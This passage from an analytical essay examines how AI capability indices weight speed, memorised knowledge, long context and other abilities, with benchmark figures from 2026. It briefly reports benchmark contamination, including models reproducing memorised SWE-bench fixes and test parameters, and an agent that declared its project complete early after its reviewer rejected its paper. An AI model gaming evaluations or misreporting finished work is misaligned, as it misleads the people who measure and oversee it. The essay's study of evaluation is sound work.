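Suppose we change the weights of ten abilities drastically, by ignoring five and doubling the weights of the other five. Then W is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2.

| Correlation between abilities | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.82 (the mean in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*) | 0.99 |

Given the correlations found among models, dropping five of the ten abilities would barely change the overall order, because the remaining five carry nearly the same information as all ten. Models with similar totals could still change places, even with a correlation of 0.99. The result also assumes that only the weights change and the tests stay the same.

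### A new index in October 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that many developers quote. Version 5, released on 28 October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%.

The index lets a high score on one test fully make up for a low score on another, but some tests allow very little compensation within a single task. In AutomationBench-AA, which sets office tasks in simulated business software, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks something it should have left alone, even if it does everything else correctly. In FrontierCode 2.0, a piece of code gets zero if it fails one essential check. Because the scores are then averaged, a model can make up for those zeros elsewhere, so how much a mistake lowers the final score depends partly on where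 in the calculation it falls.

The weights of the four categories changed little. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave agents 30%, coding 20%, general 30% and scientific reasoning 20%, according to its post archived by the newsletter The Code. If knowledge work counts as the successor to agents, each category's weight moved by five percentage points.

Wilks's result implies that this should have made little difference, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted dramatic changes in the rankings. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, grew from 3 points to 12. The model 12 points behind was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

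The category weights can't plausibly explain why the gap grew from 3 points to 12. If the tests had stayed the same, the leader would have had to be, for example, 57 points ahead in coding and science and 33 points behind in the other two categories.

The old weights can also be applied to the new tests. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The model's total is 26 with the new weights and would be 28 with the old ones, so the change in weights moves even this very uneven model by only two points.

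The change in the tests is a better explanation. Artificial Analysis replaced many of them, and the share of the index that depends on private questions or hidden answers rose from 45% to 60%. IT之家 concludes that public questions had inflated the scores of some open-weight models, because developers could train for them. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed. When Artificial Analysis made a much smaller update in August, with new grading models and a newer version of one test, it reported that the rankings stayed largely the same.

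So the episode does not contradict Wilks, but it does limit how his result can be used. Even when weights hardly matter for one set of tests, a different set may give different results. Raschka warns that a change in score between versions may come from the tests and not from the model. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, based on Epoch's design, for comparisons over time.

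Weights also matter more at the top of the table, where the models' scores are close. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 59 points, Claude Opus 5.5 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. When version 5 came out, no model led on all nine tests. Opus 5.5 was first on three, Astra was first on two, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Any model that leads on one test would come first overall if that test had enough weight.

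A moderate change in category weights can erase a model's overall lead. Suppose one model is a point ahead of another overall but 10 points behind in coding. Raising the weight of coding from 25% to about 32%, and reducing the other three weights proportionally, would make the two models tie.

At this level, the weights may matter less than how much computing effort a model uses on each task. Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. By late November, Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum setting, but that at the next one down "everyone is tied at 62". He also describes OpenAI's Astra 6.2 there as excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, a weakness users would learn little about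 from the tied scores.

### Ranking models and comparing them with people

No choice of weights or of p can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5. Neither model could store long-term memories, so doubling the weight of memory storage from 10% to 20% and shrinking the other weights in proportion lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to 51 and GPT-4's from 27 to 24. Their order and the ratio between their scores stay the same.

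Weaknesses that all models share hardly affect a ranking of models, so people who build rankings have little reason to test for them. The Artificial Analysis index consists mainly of English text tasks. Its knowledge-work test, AA-Briefcase, simulates projects that last several weeks, but a model does each task separately, without carrying over its earlier work. AA-Briefcase scores come from comparing models' work, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at a medium setting has a rating of 1,000, which converts to 25 out of 100. Because these scores are relative to other models, an index value of 59 does not mean that a model can do 59% of what a person can.

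When the comparison includes people, the weights can matter a lot, even if the models' abilities are perfectly correlated. Here are three imaginary models and a person, who scores 100 on both abilities by definition.

| | Knowledge | Memory storage | Equal weights | 75% knowledge, 25% memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 10 | 65 | 92.5 |
| Model B | 140 | 20 | 80 | 110 |
| Model C | 160 | 30 | 95 | 127.5 |
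| Person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three models stay in the same order under any positive weights, because each is better than the last at both abilities. But the person ranks ahead of all three with equal weights and behind two of them when knowledge counts for 75%. Wilks's result doesn't help here, because it relies on correlations between models, and the person's pattern of abilities differs from theirs.

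Capping each score at 100 would keep the person ahead under any weights, but the size of the models' gap would still depend on the weights. Model C would be 35 points behind with equal weights and 17.5 points behind with the other weights.

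## How much should speed count?

Language models read and write much faster than people, so the more a score rewards speed, the better they compare with people. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 points out of 100 because it is one of the broad abilities in research on human intelligence. The reasons for including speed in that research may not apply to a machine.

### Speed in human tests

Psychologists measure processing speed with tasks so simple that anyone could do them given enough time, as *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* explains. One example is pressing a key as soon as a sign appears on a screen. Almost everyone gets such tasks right, so people differ mainly in how long they take.

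In a test of difficulty, the questions get harder until most people fail, and the score is how many a person can solve without hurrying. Raven's matrices, in which people find the missing piece of a pattern, were meant to work this way. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) quotes a comparison with the high jump, where a time limit makes no sense if everyone also has to start at the lowest bar.

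Examiners often set a time limit for convenience, and the score then reflects both speed and reasoning. In Gonthier's experiment, time pressure lowered accuracy on Raven's matrices by 0.35 standard deviations. People hurried from the first question even when the limit gave them all enough time to finish without rushing.

People who react faster tend to reason somewhat better. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* cites a review of 50 years of research, which found correlations with general intelligence from −0.22 for the simplest reaction-time task to −0.4 for a choice between eight responses. The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Squaring them shows that reaction time accounts for about 5% to 16% of the variation in intelligence.

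Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, found a correlation of −0.42 between reaction time and scores on a timed reasoning test in 200 people. The correlation was slightly weaker once they statistically removed the effect of the time limit. Basic reaction speed was then unrelated to reasoning, but how much people slowed down when they had more options to choose from still correlated with it.

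Taking longer on hard questions can be a good sign. Gonthier reports that more able people spend much longer on hard problems than on easy ones, and that in some studies slower answers to hard problems were more likely to be right.

### Does the correlation apply to machines?

One explanation for the correlation compares people to computers. According to *Binet's Error*, it assumes that everyone uses essentially the same mental program for a simple task and that people with faster processors finish sooner. Faster processing might also help with reasoning, for instance by letting people use information in working memory before it fades. Psychologists still dispute whether speed causes better reasoning.

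Even if speed matters to intelligence in people, that is little reason to credit it in a language model. A company can run the same model on faster chips and get the same answers sooner without changing how the model reasons. The text in the context window also doesn't fade if the model works slowly. And because different models run different programs, a faster one may be doing less computation on each answer.

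*ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific tasks, reports a correlation of −0.22 between running time and success across fifteen agents. The correlation between simple reaction time and intelligence in people is the same, but with so few agents the match could easily be chance.

Speed matters more under the economic meaning of general intelligence. It matters least under Chollet's, because getting through experience faster doesn't reduce how much of it a system needs. If the hypothetical model X could play its 5,000 rounds of an unfamiliar game in a minute, it would still be a poor learner by Chollet's definition, though an employer might not care that it needed so many rounds.

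### How speed turns into ability

A fast model can make many attempts in the time a person needs for one. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) is 97%.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for a single problem. On a whole test, extra tries don't help with the questions that a model always gets wrong.

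The table also gives only the chance that at least one attempt is right. Someone or something still has to recognise the right answer. If the model picks one of its ten answers at random, its chance of being right is 30%, the same as with one try.

Most ways of checking answers are better than a random pick but not perfect. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, and the model submits the first answer that passes. If p is the chance of success per try, the chance that the submitted answer is right is

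p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of a model's tries are right, an accepted answer has an 81% chance of being right, and more tries don't raise that chance. If only 3% of tries are right, the chance falls to 24%, because wrong answers are so common that the checker accepts more of them than right ones, so harder problems need stricter checkers.

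A model without a checker can vote by generating many answers and choosing the most common one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers from a small model to each of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. Voting stopped helping after about 64 answers. When a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

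*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same gap with a larger model. The model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of mathematics problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. But common methods of choosing an answer without an automatic checker stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

Speed helps most where a computer can check the work. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, accepts almost no invalid proofs, so a fast model can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Tests for code are useful but less strict. Speed helps much less with legal advice or a business plan, because a person has to read each attempt and may not be able to tell which is best.

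### What extra time buys

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., November 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning engineering tasks and compared their scores given equal time. The agents scored higher with two hours, and the experts scored higher with 32. The 32 hours were the total across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. Some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts, others with fewer two-hour attempts.

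By 2026, agents could work productively for much longer. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours each. All six models tested at different time limits scored higher with more time, but their ranking changed. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. Fable caught up at a quarter of the time and led by 10 points at the full limit.

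ScienceIDE shows a similar reversal within an hour. After ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook it at about 31 minutes, so the ranking depends on the time limit.

OWE-Bench also shows how much repeated attempts help when the checker is imperfect. Agents could test their work on visible cases but were scored on hidden ones. For the seven strongest models, taking the best of eight attempts at each task added 14 to 18 points. Choosing attempts by their results on the visible cases captured only about half of that gain, and about a third on software tasks. One in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

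Cole and colleagues also compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks. The long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. Its lead would still have been 3.4 points if the better short run had always been chosen with hindsight.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, got a different result on a shape-packing puzzle. With the same total computing, three sessions by an agent using Kimi K2.7 beat one long session by 264 Elo points, which means winning about 82% of comparisons. Three sessions also beat ten short ones. The long session probably continued after the agent had stopped making good progress, whereas the runs in OWE-Bench did not.

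To find that point, Liu and colleagues compare an agent with one that keeps starting again from scratch. If one group has n independent attempts and another has m, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the first group wins with probability n / (n + m). A machine that is ten times faster and makes ten times as many attempts will beat the slower one 10 times out of 11, though perhaps by a tiny margin. At first, some agents improved faster than this baseline as they used more computing. By 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), all four were improving more slowly than the baseline, on results pooled from 14 problems.

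People showed the opposite pattern in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, where the leading contestants gained more from each later doubling of their time. In one contest that Liu and colleagues recreated, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off within runs of up to three days. The top ten human contestants overtook them in the following days. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem as they work on it. But they chose the contestants by final ranking, which favours people who improved late, and both models now have stronger successors.

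Extra time also does little for an agent that stops early. *OWE-Bench* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design when told it had eight hours instead of four, even though most of its eight-hour runs finished within four. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its automated reviewer had rejected the agent's paper.

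### A speed-up that a computer can check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

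These figures are self-reported, and they measure how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude works. The article gives a working time for the person but none for Claude, so it does not show which would do better with equal time. Anthropic also warns against relying on the multiple, which depends on how inefficient the original code was and does not translate into faster training in practice. The rise from 3 to 52 is still strong evidence of progress on the same task. The task also suits a fast model, since a computer can time each version and reject the ones that break something.

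### A fast mind with a missing ability

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "speed superintelligence", a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Such a system could be far more capable than any person without having any ability that people lack.

A common objection is that a fast mind with a missing ability only fails sooner. Bostrom's definition avoids this objection because it requires the full range of human abilities. The objection still applies to current models that lack some of those abilities. If model X keeps nothing after a session ends, running it a thousand times faster lets it complete more sessions, but it still can't carry anything from one to the next.

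The objection is too strong when an ability is weak but not missing. A model that solves a problem 3% of the time has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, so enough speed and a good checker can make up for poor reliability, though not for a success rate of zero.

At work, a person can often do the part that the model can't, but that part then limits the overall speed. If a model does a share s of a job k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

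1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, from computing. A model that does 90% of a job 50 times faster makes the whole job about 8.5 times faster, and even an infinitely fast model could not get past 10. Anthropic says it has met this limit itself, as human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code.

Waiting for experiments can have the same effect. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents must write tasks of the right difficulty for another model. Raising the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased Kimi K3's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The paper attributes the gain to better-judged difficulty. An agent can only get the difficulty right by running the other model on its drafts and adjusting them, and faster thinking would not shorten those runs.

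### The cost of reasoning at length

Many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them slower but more accurate. A model may be fast at a low effort setting and accurate at a high one, but not both at once. A fair comparison with people should therefore measure its speed and accuracy at the same setting.

The extra reasoning does not always improve results. On ScienceIDE, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote about 172,000 tokens per task and solved 36.0% of the tasks, while Astra wrote about 14,000 and solved 63.1%. Fable solved 67.1%, but it took 16.8 minutes and cost $7.90 per task, compared with 9.4 minutes and $3.56 for Astra.

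A user could run Astra twice for less than the price of one Fable attempt. If Astra's failures were independent and a perfect checker chose between the two answers, the two attempts would solve 86% of the tasks. If Astra always failed the same tasks, its score would stay at 63%, below Fable's. Without a checker, the user would have to work out which answer to trust, which could take longer than the seven minutes saved by choosing Astra.

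## How much should memorised knowledge count?

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they do well on tests of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues give general knowledge 10 points out of 100, while Chollet would give it none.

### Buying skill

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than as skill itself, because developers can produce skill by supplying built-in knowledge or training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. Given a new situation, the table copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, and developers can generate as many examples of a game as they like. But more examples would not change how the table chooses an action in a new situation.

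He also gives the real case of OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet accepts skill alone as a measure when people want the system for a single task, as when a company needs only a chess program. For broader tests, he uses the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, which deals with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which consists of abilities acquired through experience. Chollet would leave crystallised abilities, such as reading and writing, out of AI tests of generality. A system that learns efficiently should acquire them easily, so examiners can test the learning itself.

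### The case for counting knowledge

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence includes both knowledge and reasoning. One reason to count knowledge is that a person's knowledge, like their skill at chess, partly reflects how well they learn. This reason does not apply to a model that has had vastly more text to learn from than any person.

A second reason, that reasoning draws on knowledge, does carry over. A doctor who works out an unusual diagnosis has to know which diseases could cause the symptoms. Reference books help mostly when the doctor already knows what to look for. If the standard for AGI is a well-educated adult, it would also be odd to leave out the knowledge that education provides.

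The published profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 show how much the weight given to memorised knowledge matters. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are the three abilities that depend most directly on schooling.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities | 27 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Without the three schooled abilities | 9 of 70 (13%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| On-the-spot reasoning alone | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

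Without the schooled abilities, GPT-4 loses two thirds of its points and GPT-5 only half. The other seven abilities account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. The reduced score still includes long-term memory storage, because storing memories is part of learning.

### Separating recall from reasoning

Knowing facts that help with a problem is different from remembering the answer. Neither side in this dispute has a reason to reward remembered answers, but an ordinary test score doesn't distinguish the two if the model's training data contained the questions.

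Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a test and always gets those questions right, and that it answers a share a of the others correctly. Its score is then

score = c + (1 − c)a

and its accuracy on unseen questions is

a = (score − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 80% could hide quite different levels of ability.

| Share of the test memorised | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
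| 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |

Evaluators rarely know c, so they try to measure a directly. One way is to change the names and numbers in known problems. If the model scores 80% on the originals and 70% on the altered versions, the formula suggests that it had memorised about a third of the originals. But the altered versions may simply be harder, for instance because the new numbers are awkward. Evaluators can check this by giving both versions to people, whose scores would also fall if the altered versions were harder.

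A stricter test alters a problem so that the right answer changes. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three closed doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. The contestant should accept. But if the doors are glass and the contestant has picked the one with the car, switching is a mistake. A model that still advises switching has probably matched the problem to the famous one without working out the altered version.

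Evaluators can also keep their questions private, or use questions that had no known answer when the model's training data ended. These methods prevent a model from memorising the answers, but its developers can still train it on similar questions. Finally, evaluators can try to get the model to reproduce the test from memory, which would show that it has seen the test. A model that can't do this may still have seen it, because training on the test can improve a model's answers without leaving it able to quote the text.

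### A contaminated coding test

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding from August 2024. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check the result. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

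The first reason is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which was not mentioned in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

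By these figures, about 82 problems were faulty, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But the 59.4% fault rate applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to find out what they remembered. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and in strong cases another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem after seeing a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another problem word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash provided details of the description and the fix, including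 line numbers.

Faulty tests make this kind of memory more valuable. A model that has seen the original fix can supply a function name that a good programmer could not guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full test. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

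Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the 80.9% could overstate or understate coding ability. OpenAI published examples of memorised problems but not the share each model had memorised, so the formula above can't correct the score. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

### Can practice buy a reasoning score?

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, so that memorised knowledge would help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind.

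Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026. The second figure comes from OpenAI's own table, but even a much lower one would be hard to explain if language models only retrieved stored answers. In 2019 Chollet thought the deep learning models of the time were much like his lookup table. He said later methods might generalise better, but that high skill alone would not prove that they did.

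Sceptics can answer the new scores with Chollet's own argument. Once developers know what a type of puzzle looks like, they can generate thousands more and train a model on them. In 2019 Chollet made this objection to tests that used new levels of a video game, because developers had the program that generated them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar objection to ARC, warning that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstraction puzzle and not general intelligence.

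A high ARC score does not establish high intelligence in Chollet's sense unless we also know how much the system had practised. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet's view. But the survey compares how much the systems cost to run, while Chollet is mainly concerned with how much experience they needed. A system could be cheap to run on each puzzle because its developers had trained it heavily on similar ones.

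To judge whether training improved more than the score, evaluators can test how well the skill transfers. They can change the type of puzzle, as ARC-AGI-3 does with interactive environments, or use problems that nobody has solved.

### Problems with no known answer

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of these problems that had no known solution in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered difficult and significant. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

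GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, which cost $218, and proved another, which cost $247. In further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, it solved three more. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, but in only one of three at each of two others. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, mostly because so many failed.

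Astra's score of 3% doesn't put it below people, since mathematicians had not solved any of the 68 problems either, and nearly all educated adults would score 0. Having to write proofs in Lean also makes the task harder. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because the Lean version had to derive a result that the paper could cite.

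The two solutions are good evidence that Astra can do more than recall answers, but they don't show that it could have found them without knowledge. Epoch AI gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, all from 2022 or earlier, where they could look up methods.

The September score was soon out of date as a guide to what AI could do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The models Epoch AI had tested by then could not have learned these solutions in training, because the latest of their published knowledge cutoffs was June. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any problem whose solution appeared before the model's cutoff.

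### Which of the autumn proofs have outsiders checked?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced solutions to some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Many came with a proof in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows, but someone still has to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the strongest independent verification. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof a day later, as did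 the Mathlib Initiative, which works on Lean's mathematical library. They used several checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own check. He found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family known as Dirichlet L-functions, though not the broadest versions.

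The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. The lack of a decision is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct, because the rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

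Independent support for OpenAI's results is more limited.

- Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted a proof on 10 November that the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI had convened the committee itself. The proof covers only the first half of the official problem, and the physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which was still unpublished.
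- For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations can break down in finite time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the written paper. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code contains a correct solution. The result seems eligible for the Clay prize only through a disputed loophole, according to Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*
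- The Exponential Time Hypothesis puts a limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI published a disproof in October, with a Lean version. Two of the researchers who first proposed the hypothesis joined the group examining it, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that the group said its participation was not a certification.
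- The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs in order to point in every direction. OpenAI published a proof for any number of dimensions in October, and independent checking had only just begun at the end of that month.

### What the proofs owe to knowledge

These results came from combining existing knowledge with new reasoning. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says the Navier–Stokes solution follows a strategy close to one that three mathematicians had already suggested. The Yang–Mills proof, which covers the first half of that problem, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the problem's official statement, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished this half by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable earlier work that an AI could draw on for the second half, and guesses that its solution is "pretty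 far off".

Memorised knowledge should carry some weight, because it probably helped AI models make recent discoveries in mathematics. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that the proof uses many things people "had toyed with" but never put together. A model that knows thousands of techniques has more of them to combine. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that relied on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem.

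People's contributions also affect how much credit a model deserves. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. OpenAI attributes the Navier–Stokes proof to an internal system, but the European Mathematical Society says OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. The Erdős benchmark is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because no mathematician helps during an attempt.

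The objection about practice also applies to mathematics, though less strongly than to ARC. A program such as Lean can check any number of attempted proofs, so developers have plenty of training material. But memorised answers would be little help with a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so solving one requires a broad ability to combine and extend what is known. That counts as general skill within mathematics, even if it took an enormous amount of training. Such success is much weaker evidence that the same model could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person.

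## Does a long context make up for missing long-term memory?

By October 2026, nearly all the leading models could take in about a million tokens at once, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That is roughly 750,000 words, far more than a person can hold in mind. But a context window is different from long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

### What a session leaves behind

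A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that she is allergic to nuts.

1. During the session, her message is in the context window. The model can use it in every reply, but its weights stay the same.
2. If the conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarise the oldest text, and the allergy may disappear with it.
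3. When the session ends, the window empties. On Tuesday the model has no trace of the message unless the software saved it.
4. If the software saved a note, it can put the note into Tuesday's window, where the model reads it like any other text.
5. If developers had instead trained the model on Monday's conversation, its weights would have changed. It might then recall the allergy with nothing in the window.

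Training a model on new material can damage its older skills, and a company that serves millions of people from one set of weights can't store each person's private information in them. Saved text avoids both problems, but the model has to find and read it again each time.

An assistant that gathers 20,000 tokens a day fills a one-million-token window in 50 days and a window ten times larger in 500. If the software summarises each day in 1,000 tokens, the smaller window can hold more than two and a half years, but 95% of the text is lost. Summarising the summaries loses more. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each round has only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

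A full window is also expensive to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a standard price of $10 per million input tokens, so on day 50 each question would cost about $10 for the input alone, though OpenAI has separate rates for text that its system has already processed and cached. A person who remembers the last 50 days can answer a question without going through them all again.

### What long-context tests find

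The simplest long-context test hides one sentence in a long text. *KV-Fold* (2026) describes a version in which researchers take 16,384 tokens from a book and insert a sentence that gives a "magic number" for an uncommon word, such as "amaranth". At the end they ask the model for the number. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got it right in all twenty trials at each of four distances. When the researchers gave the model each chunk of text in isolation, it scored 0%, because the number was random and the model couldn't infer it without seeing the sentence.

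Leading models are nearly perfect at finding a sentence planted in a long text. *SCOUT* (2026) says this creates an illusion that they have mastered such texts, and cites an earlier benchmark on which accuracy fell sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the text only implied the key information.

The simple test is easy partly because the question repeats words from the planted sentence. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes this clue. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to tell which sentence matters. Newer tests have partly adopted this approach. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that even the planted-sentence tests it uses often lack obvious overlap in wording.

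MRCR makes the search harder by planting several similar items. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for instance for a poem about tapirs, among many other requests. It then has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the third poem. In the eight-needle version there are eight such answers, so finding a poem about tapirs isn't enough. OpenAI reports these scores for its own models:

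| Length of text, in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

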